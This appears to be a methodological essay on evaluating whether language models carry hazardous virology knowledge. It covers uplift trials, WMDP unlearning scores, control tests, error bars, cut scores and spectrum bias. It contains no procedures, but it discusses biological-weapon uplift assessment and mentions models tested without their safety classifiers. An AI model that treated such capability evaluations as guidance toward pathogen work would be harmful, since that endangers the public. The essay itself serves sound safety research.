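*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares three ways of testing unlearned models on WMDP and finds that they can lead to drastically different conclusions about how well unlearning worked. With two of the three, the RMU model did about as well as the original model on WMDP-Chem, which it was not meant to forget, while the NPO models did worse. The disturbance from RMU therefore seems mostly confined to the unlearned subjects, so a normal score on another subject can't rule it out.

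### When most people score zero

Human participants can also score near the minimum. In Reflection AI's small uplift trial of Beam and Kimi K3, an expert marked each participant's plan for reconstructing a virus against 14 pass/fail indicators, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the required sequence.

Eight of the ten people using K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The average was 6.6 for K3 and 0.4 for Beam, so the other nonzero scores must have been about 10 for K3 and about 4 for Beam. Without the top scorer, K3's average would fall to about 1.1.

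Researchers often use the median when one person has distorted the average, but here both medians were zero. The K3 median would still have been zero if four users had scored 56 and the other six zero. When most people score at the floor, the average depends on the one or two who score higher, and their scores don't affect the median.

A participant who scored zero with a model's help gained nothing from it that the rubric could detect, because nobody can score below zero. The zeros therefore give some support to Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it can't show how many of the top scorer's 56 points were due to K3.

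The 17 people who scored zero may not have been equally far from a workable plan. The rubric's developers left out several key indicators so that it couldn't serve as a guide for attackers. Someone who got only the omitted indicators right would therefore score zero, the same as someone who wrote nothing useful.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the randomised laboratory trial, had a similar problem despite being much larger. Its 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with ordinary internet access (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters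 or more than doubled it.

The gap was larger in cell culture, an easier task in the same trial, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference of 13.5 points fell just short of statistical significance. The models may help more with cell culture than with the other tasks, but the success rates on this task were also far enough from zero and from the maximum for a difference in ability to show.

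Ratios are especially unreliable when the baseline score is near the floor. In Zhang and colleagues' study, access to models multiplied novices' average VCT score by 5.4, but the score without models was based on about three correct answers. One more correct answer would have lowered the ratio to about 4, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8.

### Models bunched together

Reflection AI compared 13 models on the HPCT. All of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the 31% expert reference, but the top five were within one point of each other, so the test hardly distinguishes the leaders.

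Even the best model missed 39% of the questions, so the bunching is not an ordinary ceiling effect. The Fragment Design task from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, in which a model divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could reassemble, has a clearer ceiling. Given three attempts, 11 of the 13 models solved each of the ten sequences at least once. Beam tied with the best models on that measure, but it succeeded on 82.1% of single attempts, while three models never failed. Repeated attempts quickly push scores toward the maximum, because a model that succeeds on 80% of single attempts has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.2³).

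A plateau is a level well below 100% that successive models reach but do not pass. The HPCT scores could be an early sign of one, or the models could be similar in ability. Testing thirteen downloadable models at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right, and Reflection AI does not offer a cause.

If there is a plateau, flawed questions are one possible explanation. Exact-match scoring makes a test very sensitive to mistakes in its answer key, because a single wrong statement can make the whole question impossible. Suppose each question has six statements and 8% of the official judgements are wrong, independently of one another. Only 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of the questions would then have a fully correct key, so even a perfect virologist would score about 61%. In the formula for the S-shaped curve, a lower maximum d would replace the 1:

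P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The lower maximum also shrinks gaps between groups. If 40% of questions are impossible, a 50-point gap on the rest becomes a 30-point gap on the whole test.

Another possibility is that models really do lack knowledge that virologists pass on in the lab and rarely write down. Models trained on similar text would tend to lack the same knowledge. The questions they miss would then be the most valuable part of the test, because progress on them would indicate a new capability.

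Technical faults can produce a similar pattern. On the HPCT and two other tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software would have treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring, but an unnoticed fault could lower several models' scores at once.

Researchers can start by checking whether the leading models miss the same questions. If five models each get 60% right and their errors are independent, about 99% of the questions will be solved by at least one model, so there is no common barrier. If the five together solve only 62%, there is a common barrier, and the researchers should examine the questions that none of them solved.

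| Check on the shared failures | If the questions are flawed | If the limit is real |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the models' wrong answers | Strong models often agree on one answer | Answers are more scattered |
| Give the models a source with the missing information | They still disagree with the key | They usually reach the official answer |
| Ask new experts to answer without seeing the key | Experts agree with one another but not with the key | Experts with the right speciality tend to match the key |

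The first check is the easiest but the weakest, because models trained on the same textbooks can share a misconception. The last is probably the best. The experts should also review some questions that the models got right, without knowing which are which, so that they don't look for errors only in the suspect ones. They may need a lot of time. SecureBio's 31% is above the median score of experts who answered HPCT questions in their own fields, so ordinary expert scores do little to confirm that the key is right.

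### Ways to widen the range

Harder questions can bring down scores near the maximum, but they can also push the weaker group's scores to chance or zero. A test for both novices and leading models needs questions of many difficulties, most of which will be too easy or too hard to provide much information about any one group. Good questions are also expensive. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's 4,157 questions, or about $48 each, and these were short four-option questions rather than troubleshooting problems.

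Partial credit can make differences between groups easier to see when scores are near zero. If two groups judge individual statements correctly 55% and 65% of the time, exact-match scoring on six-statement questions would give them about 3% and 8%, a gap of 5 points. Credit for each correct judgement would show the full 10-point gap. But it would also raise the chance level from 1.6% to about 50%, because random guessing gets half of the statements right, and that would leave only half of the scale for real differences.

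In the laboratory trial, the researchers applied the same idea by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people with models than without them completed the step. The estimated probability that access to models helped people to progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The main outcome had not shown this difference between the groups. However, partial progress may not matter much in practice, because someone who has almost assembled a virus still doesn't have one. The researchers say only that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually.

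Open answers remove the options and almost all of the benefit of guessing, but they need grading. Three language models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B) graded the answers for WCB. They were also among the 13 models that Reflection AI tested, so each helped to grade its own answers. A majority vote limits the effect, because a model can't pass its own answer without a vote from one of the other two, but all three could still favor the same style. Human experts would avoid this problem but would cost much more.

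When developers improve a test's questions in a new version, the new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues reported in February 2026 that experts scored 31.0% on the HPCT. Reflection AI compared models' scores on a version released that July with a 31% reference. If the reference comes from the older version, the experts and the models answered different sets of questions, and the revision could explain some of the gap between their scores.

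Developers can restore the comparison by running a few old models on both versions. If an old model scored 50% on the old version and scores 42% on the new one, a newer model that scores 48% on the new version is an improvement. This works only while the old models remain available, and it doesn't update the human scores. To compare models with people, developers could keep some old questions in each new version and use only the scores on those, though these questions are the most likely to have leaked into training data.

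## Combining several comparisons and judging their precision

Any single comparison leaves more than one possible explanation for a difference in scores. Virologists differ from novices in schooling as well as laboratory skill, and unlearning may damage a model's ability to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question as well as its knowledge of pathogens. Combining several comparisons can rule out more of these explanations, but only if the comparisons have different weaknesses.

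Researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios of two comparisons if the errors in those comparisons are unrelated. Suppose the rival explanation is that a test measures general biology. In the earlier invented example, comparing virologists with plant biologists gave a ratio of 4.75. If a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models has a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is about 14, which raises confidence in the test from 50% to 93%. Five comparisons with a ratio of 1.06 each, like the one between virologists and people with no biology background, would raise it only to 57%.

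Multiplying overstates the evidence if the comparisons share a flaw. For example, if anyone who knows virologists' jargon can guess the answers, virologists will outscore plant biologists and an unfiltered model will outscore a filtered one for the same reason.

### What each explanation predicts

Each column of the table shows the gap to expect if a benchmark measured only the quality named at the top. Each comparison lists first the group expected to know more or refuse less. The entries are judgements based on how researchers form the groups, not measurements.

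| Groups compared | Hazard knowledge | Benign biology | General capability | Willingness to answer | Test-taking skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and people without biology | Large | Large | Small | Small | Small |
| Virologists and plant biologists | Large | Small | None | None | None |
| Newer and older models | Large | Large | Large | Either direction | Large |
| Original and unlearned model | Large | Small | Small | Small | Possibly large |
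| Unfiltered and filtered model | Large | Small | None | None | Small |
| Virology-trained copy and soil-science-trained copy | Large | Small | None | None | None |
| Helpful-only and released model | None | None | None | Large | None |

A benchmark that measures hazard knowledge should show a large gap in every row except the last. No other column has this pattern, although two of the comparisons are almost useless on their own. Four of the five explanations predict a large gap between newer and older models, so that comparison does little to distinguish them. The helpful-only comparison can rule out only willingness to answer, because the other four predict no gap.

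The table has no column for ordinary virology because its entries would match those for hazard knowledge. Virologists know more about both than plant biologists do, and filters and unlearning remove both. Adding more groups of these kinds won't show which of the two a benchmark measures, so researchers also need to give the same groups a second test.

### Comparing two drops

A control test covers material that should not separate the groups, or should separate them less. Researchers subtract the change on the control test from the change on the hazard test:

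difference = (drop on hazard test) − (drop on control test).

Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 36.2 points on WMDP-Bio and 1.5 on MMLU. Subtracting the MMLU drop from the WMDP-Bio drop gives 34.7 points and removes any damage that lowers both scores equally. Li and colleagues also tried an older unlearning method called SSD on Zephyr-7B, which lowered its scores by 10.3 points on WMDP-Bio and 17.0 on MMLU. The difference is −6.7 points, a clear sign of general damage.

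The result depends heavily on the control. The table uses Li and colleagues' scores for their own method, which lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 36.2 points for Zephyr-7B and 45.4 for Yi-34B.

| Control test | Zephyr-7B: drop on control | Zephyr-7B: difference | Yi-34B: drop on control | Yi-34B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 1.5 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU, college biology | 0.7 | 35.5 | 6.3 | 39.1 |
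| WMDP-Chem | 3.7 | 32.5 | 4.2 | 41.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 29.5 | 6.7 | 28.9 | 16.5 |

The overall MMLU score is a weak control because most of the benchmark's 57 subjects have nothing to do with viruses. It can show that a model has become worse at everything, but not that the model has lost ordinary virology knowledge or now fails to choose an answer letter whenever a question contains virological terms. Either fault would also lower the model's score on benign virology questions, so using those questions as the control would remove most of the fault's effect.

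The remaining differences of 6.7 and 16.5 points are also hard to interpret, because the models started with different scores on the two tests and fell to about chance on both. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 40.5 points above chance on WMDP-Bio and 27.4 points above chance on virology. It lost 89% of its margin on WMDP-Bio and 108% of its margin on virology, where it ended slightly below chance. Yi-34B lost 88% and 91%. By this measure, unlearning removed benign virology knowledge at least as thoroughly as the WMDP-Bio material, and the apparent extra effect on hazard knowledge disappears.

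Equal changes in points can also represent unequal changes in ability. On questions that nobody can guess, with the S-shaped curve used earlier (a = 1), a fall from 60% to 50% means a loss of 0.41 units of ability, and a fall from 90% to 80% means a loss of 0.81. If a model's score fell 10 points on each test in this way, the difference between the two drops would be zero, even though the model had lost twice as much ability on the easier test.

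A good control therefore has the same format as the hazard test and questions that are about equally hard for the original model. Researchers could also stop unlearning partway, before either score reaches chance. Even then, a small difference would be ambiguous, because hazardous virology depends on ordinary virology, and scores on a valid hazard test should fall when a model loses ordinary virology knowledge.

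The same subtraction works for people. In data from Zhang and colleagues, the experts' lead over unaided novices on the VCT exceeded their lead on the MBCT by less than 9.9 points. Molecular biology is a much stricter control than a general-knowledge quiz would be.

### Checking whether format explains the scores

Two tests may agree because they measure the same construct or because they have the same format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these explanations apart. Researchers measure at least two constructs ("traits") with at least two formats ("methods") and tabulate the correlations between all the tests.

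The correlations in this example are invented. The diagonal values are reliabilities, which measure how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself.

| | Pathogens, select-all | Pathogens, written | Molecular biology, select-all | Molecular biology, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, select-all | 0.90 | | | |
| Pathogens, written | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Molecular biology, select-all | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | |
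| Molecular biology, written | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The two pathogen tests correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same construct agree. The select-all tests share a format but correlate at only 0.55, which is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different constructs agree less. Tests that share neither construct nor format correlate at 0.40, so sharing a format raises the correlation (to 0.55 and 0.50), but by less than sharing a construct does. If the same-construct and same-format correlations were swapped, the tests would mostly be measuring how well a model handles a format.

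A group difference alone cannot show why one group scored higher. Virologists might outscore novices on two select-all tests because they know both subjects better or because they are better at answering select-all questions.

This concern is realistic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Existing benchmarks don't pair every construct with every format, so the study grouped them by the concept they are meant to measure and compared correlations within and between groups. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept.

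Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks belonged under a different label. BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. The same check on WMDP-Bio would show whether it correlates more strongly with other hazard tests or with tests of benign biology.

Their analysis of individual questions is another option. It fits two statistical models, one in which a single ability explains the answers to both benchmarks and one in which a separate ability explains the answers to each, then compares how well they predict a withheld 20% of the answers. If separate abilities predict the withheld VCT and MBCT answers no better than a shared one, there is little reason to treat the two tests as measuring different things.

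Group comparisons can fix a weakness of the matrix for hazard benchmarks. Among ordinary models, knowledge of pathogens and knowledge of molecular biology rise together, so even perfect tests of the two would correlate strongly. Including filtered models, which have much less of one than of the other, would create cases where the two scores could diverge.

### Stating the expected relations first

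A nomological network is a stated set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable measures. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that such networks are the best available basis for claims about what language models can do. The procedure has four steps.

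1. Describe the capability as a set of narrower tasks, and state how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a test for each task. Check that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with independent tests of the same task, and that it predicts real outcomes where these exist.
3. Combine the task scores and check whether they correlate with other capabilities as expected.
4. If they don't, revise the tests or the network.

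For practical virology, the tasks might include diagnosing a failed cell culture and spotting contamination. In the network, the score would be strongly related to blind-graded laboratory troubleshooting, moderately related to molecular biology and, among models of equal general capability, almost unrelated to history. Filtering out virology papers would lower the score, but removing refusals would not. Each known-groups check tests one link in the network.

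Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires a construct to exist and to cause the scores, which Freiesleben considers hard to establish for language models. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether evidence supports a particular use of the scores, which Freiesleben thinks leaves the construct too vague. Borsboom has objected that correlations, however large, are never enough. Filtering experiments partly address this objection, because researchers change what a model learns and observe a change in its score.

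The fourth step is the weakest. When results contradict the network, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for hazard benchmarks too, but if researchers can revise the network after every surprising result, they can protect any test from failure. They should therefore publish the relations they expect and the results that would contradict them before collecting data.

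### How precise is a score?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its developers could have written, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures this uncertainty with the standard error. For n independent questions and a proportion p of correct answers,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 100 questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 50% to 70%.

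Running the model again reduces only part of this error. If each question gets K answers, the variance of the average score is

(variation in difficulty between questions + variation between answers ÷ K) ÷ n.

More runs per question shrink the second term but not the first. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run per question and 3.5 for four, and it never falls below 2.9 however many runs are added. Reaching 2.9 points with one run per question would take 300 questions.

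Beam's 37.9% on WCB came from three runs of 96 questions. Treating all 288 responses as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points. If the three responses to each question always scored the same, the standard error would be 5.0 points. The questions also belong to only 46 scenarios, so the standard error could reach about 7 points if a model tended to get whole scenarios right or wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

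Testing two models on the same questions makes the estimated gap between them more precise, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models score 60% and 50% on 100 questions. An analysis that treats the scores as independent gives the 10-point gap a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from −3.7 to 23.7. If the models' question-by-question results correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.95 points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7.

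The difference between two drops is less precise than either drop alone because it includes the errors from both tests. If each drop has a standard error of 4.95 points, their difference has a standard error of 7.0 points. Narrowing the confidence interval for the difference to ±5 points would take about 750 questions on each test.

Published error bars may be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), work by Messing from the same year found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

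### People and model families are also samples

Ten novices are ten people however many questions they answer. If one of them is unusually persistent, that affects all of that person's answers. A standard correction gives the number of independent answers that a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where N is the number of answers, m is the number per person, and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. Zhang and colleagues' ten novices gave 120 VCT answers, so about 60 without models, or six each. If r were 0.2, those 60 would be worth 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30. With unlimited questions, ten people's answers would never be worth more than 50.

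Models from one family are related in a similar way, since they usually share a developer and much of their training data. Kimi K2.6 and K3, for example, are not two independent cases. Desai and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families, and their 53 models came from 31 families. The number of independent cases also strongly affects the precision of a correlation. With 13 independent models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.90. With 50, the interval is still 0.52 to 0.82.

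When several modified models are compared with the same baseline, any error in the baseline's score affects every comparison. All four filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored below the unfiltered one, but there was only one unfiltered training run. If that run scored high by chance, all four gaps are too large. Repeating the unfiltered run would be more informative than training a fifth filtered model.

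A confidence interval for the gap between two groups of people should allow for both the people and the questions. One method is a crossed random-effects model:

log-odds of a correct answer = group average + person's ability + question's easiness.

One kind of statistical model treats the people and the questions as samples from larger populations. It makes more assumptions than the bootstrap does. Zhang and colleagues used models of this kind for qualitative measures, such as the clarity of participants' writing.

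1. Draw people at random from each group, with replacement, until each group is back to its original size.
2. Draw questions in the same way, using the same draw for both groups.
3. Calculate the gap in scores.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Neither method can make up for having few people. If true ability within each group has a standard deviation of 10 points, then with ten experts and ten novices the standard error of the gap is at least √(10² ÷ 10 + 10² ÷ 10) ≈ 4.5 points. The 95% interval is therefore at least about ±9 points, even with unlimited questions.

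### A proposed study

Researchers have run many of these comparisons separately, on different benchmarks and with different controls. The study proposed below would run them on a single hazard benchmark. Its sample sizes and limits are illustrative.

The study would use about 300 questions on practical virology with dangerous pathogens, and the same number on benign virology and routine molecular biology, matched for format and difficulty. A third of the questions in each set would also have a written-answer version. The human groups would be 40 virologists, 40 molecular biologists who do not work on viruses, and 40 plant biologists. Everyone would answer 15 randomly chosen questions from each select-all test, with the same time limit and bonus for correct answers.

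| Comparison | Prediction fixed in advance | Result against the benchmark | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and molecular biologists | Virologists' lead on the hazard test exceeds their lead on molecular biology by more than 5 points | The excess is below 5 points | Expert–novice gaps, with different experts for each test |
| Virologists and plant biologists | Virologists lead by more than 5 points on the hazard test | The lead is below 5 points | Nothing comparable for the VCT |
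| Unfiltered and filtered model, two training runs each | The hazard gap exceeds the benign-virology gap by more than 5 points | The excess is below 5 points | Filtered models tested on WMDP-Bio and MMLU, with one unfiltered run |
| Virology-trained and soil-science-trained copy | The virology copy leads, once an independent check confirms that it improved | The lead is close to zero | Biology training of gpt-oss, without a control copy |
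| Helpful-only and released model, on questions both answered | The gap is within ±5 points | The gap is outside ±5 points | Both kinds of model, but rarely compared this way |
| Select-all and written versions | The two hazard tests correlate more strongly than the two select-all tests | Format matters more than subject | Desai and colleagues' analysis of other benchmarks |

A row with a 5-point limit is conclusive only if the whole 95% interval falls on one side of the limit or, for the helpful-only comparison, entirely inside or entirely outside the range. For example, a 2-point gap between two models would show that they are equivalent if the interval were ±2 points, but not if it were ±8.

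*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a similar design for another purpose, and two of its safeguards would be useful here. The first is to compare two sets of answers from the same model, to check that the method finds no gap where none exists. The second is to include a change with a known effect, such as telling a model the answers to 10% of the questions, to check that the method can detect a real gap.

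Forty people per group is a compromise between precision and cost. Suppose the difference between a person's scores on the hazard and molecular biology tests has a standard deviation of 17 points within each group. The interval for the first comparison would then be about ±7.5 points with 40 people per group and ±15 with ten, before allowing for variation between questions. In the earlier invented example of a reversal, virologists led by 10 points on one test and trailed by 9 on the other. That 19-point difference would be clear with 40 people per group.

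For the helpful-only comparison, repeated runs are worth the money. The same questions are hard for two models with the same knowledge, so the variation between questions largely cancels, and most of the remaining error comes from random variation in the answers, which repeated runs average out. Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty, the standard error of the gap on 300 questions would fall from 3.3 points with one run to about 1.1 with ten.

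Researchers would also need to agree in advance on how to interpret mixed results. If the filtered models scored lower as predicted but virologists had no special lead, the benchmark would probably measure what models learn from virology papers rather than what virologists learn in the lab. If virologists led but filtering made no difference, researchers would have to check that the filtered models lacked the facts in the removed papers before blaming the benchmark.

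## Why separated groups do not show where danger begins

If every comparison in the proposed study came out as predicted, researchers would have good evidence that higher scores go with more hazardous knowledge, but they still wouldn't know what score should worry a developer. Similarly, a thermometer can rank patients correctly by temperature, but doctors have to observe what happens to patients to learn at what temperature a fever becomes dangerous.

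### What harm depends on besides capability

A score on a hazard benchmark depends mainly on the test-taker's capability:

score = f(capability) + error.

The chance of harm depends on capability and on much else:

chance of harm = h(capability, actor, materials, laboratory skill, defences).

A known-groups check tests only the first equation. If virologists outscore novices, f probably rises with capability. But the harm threshold, the level of capability at which real-world risk becomes unacceptable, depends on h and on how much risk people will accept.

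*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate that people reach by ladder. The rungs are whatever an actor needs, such as money, training, materials and a laboratory. Every actor starts with some rungs, and an AI model can add others. The same added rungs might bring a trained virologist to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

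One of the essay's examples is a 2026 study in which researchers used genome models to design thousands of bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The work took expert researchers, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it is good evidence of how much such models help a well-equipped team but very weak evidence of how much they would help a novice.

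### Two invented harm curves

Suppose a model's score on a virology test equals its chance of giving an attacker a workable plan. A trained attacker with a laboratory could get the materials and carry out a workable plan half of the time, and a novice could do so one time in twenty. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.5 × score for the trained attacker and 0.05 × score for the novice. (This ignores what either could do without a model.)

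The human groups in the table have averages close to the real ones on the VCT, about 5% for novices and 22% for experts.

| Model's score | Trained attacker succeeds | Novice attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% (average of human novices) | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 12% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 22% (average of human experts) | 11% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |

If people will accept at most a 2% chance of success per attempt, the harm threshold for trained attackers is a score of 4%, just below the novices' average. For novice attackers it is 40%, well above the experts' average. If people will accept 6%, the threshold for trained attackers rises to 12%, between the two groups' averages, and novice attackers do not reach a 6% chance of success at any score.

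The threshold also depends on defences. If stricter checks on DNA orders halved everyone's chance of getting the materials, the 2% limit would correspond to a score of 8% for trained attackers and 80% for novices. The model, the test and the gap between virologists and novices would not have changed.

The 17-point gap is equally likely wherever the harm threshold lies, so it gives no evidence about where the threshold is, however many people the researchers test. The gap still matters because if a test can't rank people or models by the relevant capability, no score on it can mark a harm threshold.

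### How medical educators derive a cut score

Medical educators use known groups to set cut scores, which divide test-takers into two classes. A common way to do this is the contrasting-groups method. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, published by the American testing organisation ETS, takes its account of the method from a 1982 manual by Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky.

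1. Decide who is competent and who is not, without using the test.
2. Give the test to both groups.
3. Draw each group's scores as a curve, scaled so that the areas under the two curves are equal.
4. Put the cut score where the curves cross. A score just below it is more typical of the weaker group, and a score just above it is more typical of the stronger group.

*Simulation-based assessment of upper abdominal ultrasound skills* (Teslak, Post and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a simulator that tests how well people scan organs such as the liver and gallbladder. Twenty-five medical students with no ultrasound experience had a median score of 25.7%, and five radiologists had a median of 85.1%. The researchers set the pass mark at 50.9%, which every radiologist passed and every student failed.

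The published averages and standard deviations reproduce this cut. The students averaged 24.92% with a standard deviation of 9.59 points, and the radiologists averaged 81.62% with a standard deviation of 11.66. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the height of each curve at a score x is

height = e^(−(x − average)² ÷ (2 × SD²)) ÷ (SD × √(2π)).

The curves cross at x = 50.9, where both heights are about 0.0011. This cut is slightly below 53.3%, the midpoint of the two averages, because the radiologists' scores are more spread out.

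No student or radiologist scored between 40.5%, the best student's score, and 56.8%, the lowest radiologist's. Any cut in that range would have separated the two groups without error, so its exact position depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Five radiologists are too few to establish that shape. If the standard deviation of their scores were 20 points, for example, the cut would fall to about 46%.

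Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018) warn in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* that small groups make the results sensitive to outliers. They propose calculating the expected errors from the fitted curves as well as counting the errors that occurred. On Teslak and colleagues' curves, the expected errors are about 0.3% of students passing and 0.4% of radiologists failing.

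The choice of measures also affected the result. Teslak and colleagues began with 60 pass/fail measures and kept the 37 that separated these same students and radiologists. Selecting measures this way exaggerates the gap, as it did for GPQA Diamond. Most students passed the measures of whether they had examined an organ systematically, so none of those measures separated the groups. Yet a doctor who can't do this should not be scanning patients. A known-groups check gives a reason to drop a skill that both groups have, even though that skill can be essential to a safe decision.

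### What is missing for hazards

Despite these problems, 50.9% is a reasonable cut for deciding whether a trainee has enough skill to move on to the next stage, such as training with patients. The students and radiologists differ in the skill this decision depends on. A trainee who fails can practise and try again, and one who passes too early will still have a supervisor. Researchers can later check how well the successful trainees scan real patients, and move the cut if necessary.

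A benchmark developer could calculate the same crossing point for virologists and novices. It would separate test-takers who score like virologists from those who score like novices. But virologists are not known to be dangerous as a group, and nobody has shown that novices with a model's help are harmless. The equivalent groups would be models that had helped people carry out attacks and models that attackers had tried to use without success. Researchers have no such groups and could not ethically create them.

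The crossing point also gives equal weight to the two mistakes. If passing an unskilled student were 100 times as bad as failing a skilled radiologist, the best cut on Teslak and colleagues' curves would rise to about 60%, and the radiologist who scored 56.8% would fail. For a hazard benchmark, clearing a dangerous model is probably the worse mistake, which would be a reason to lower the cut. How far to lower it depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much benefit would be lost by withholding a useful model, and the groups' scores don't measure either.

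### Spectrum bias

Comparing very different groups can also make a test look more accurate than it is on the cases in between. Doctors call this spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed studies to find out why many diagnostic tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. One cause was that the studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which could make a test seem better than it was at both detecting a disease and ruling it out.

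*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens. Every test has some error, and an error is most likely to change the result for someone close to the cut-off. If a study includes only people who are clearly sick or clearly healthy, few of them are close enough for an error to change their result. A pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or not pregnant at all, than among women who might be a few days pregnant.

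A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. But in the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

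The difference matters to a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection. With the first pair of figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection:

(0.10 × 0.97) ÷ (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 0.78.

With the second pair, it means a 50% chance. A doctor who relied on the clinic study would be far too confident in prescribing antibiotics.

*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter from a university course, links the problem to studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, because these tend to include unusually clear cases. Known-groups checks recruit people in the same way. Teslak and colleagues acknowledge that using such distant groups is a limitation, but argue that a measure that can't separate students from radiologists is unlikely to separate people whose skills are closer. This is a good reason to discard measures that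 fail the check, but it doesn't show that measures that pass can be trusted with close cases.

Another simulator study, *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?* (Nielsen, Clausen and colleagues, 2022), included an intermediate group. It tested 36 physicians on ultrasound scanning of the heart: 16 novices with fewer than 20 scans, 10 intermediates with 20 to 200, and 10 experienced physicians with more than 1,000. The contrasting-groups method gave a pass mark of 48 out of 50. All the experienced physicians passed and all the novices failed, so Nielsen and colleagues reported no errors.

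Only two of the ten intermediates passed, and the study can't show whether the other eight should have. Novices averaged about 25 points, intermediates about 40 and experienced physicians about 50. The passing score was high because the experienced physicians' scores hardly varied. If it had been set halfway between the novices' and experienced physicians' averages, at about 38, the average intermediate would have passed. The average novice would still have failed, and the average experienced physician would still have passed.

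A benchmark that reliably separates novices from experts can still misclassify language models that score near the cutoff. Suppose novices average 5%, experts average 22%, and an evaluator sets the cutoff halfway between them, at 13.5%. If scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, someone whose true score equals either average will land on the wrong side of the cutoff about 4% of the time. Two successive models with true scores of 12% and 15% will each land on the wrong side about 38% of the time. Developers usually need to compare models about this close together.

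### Testing the step from expert scores to danger

People who conclude that a model is dangerous because it outscores virologists often assume that a novice with the model could do much of what a virologist can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested a similar assumption. The researchers chose leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, partly for their performance on the VCT and other laboratory benchmarks, and ran them without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

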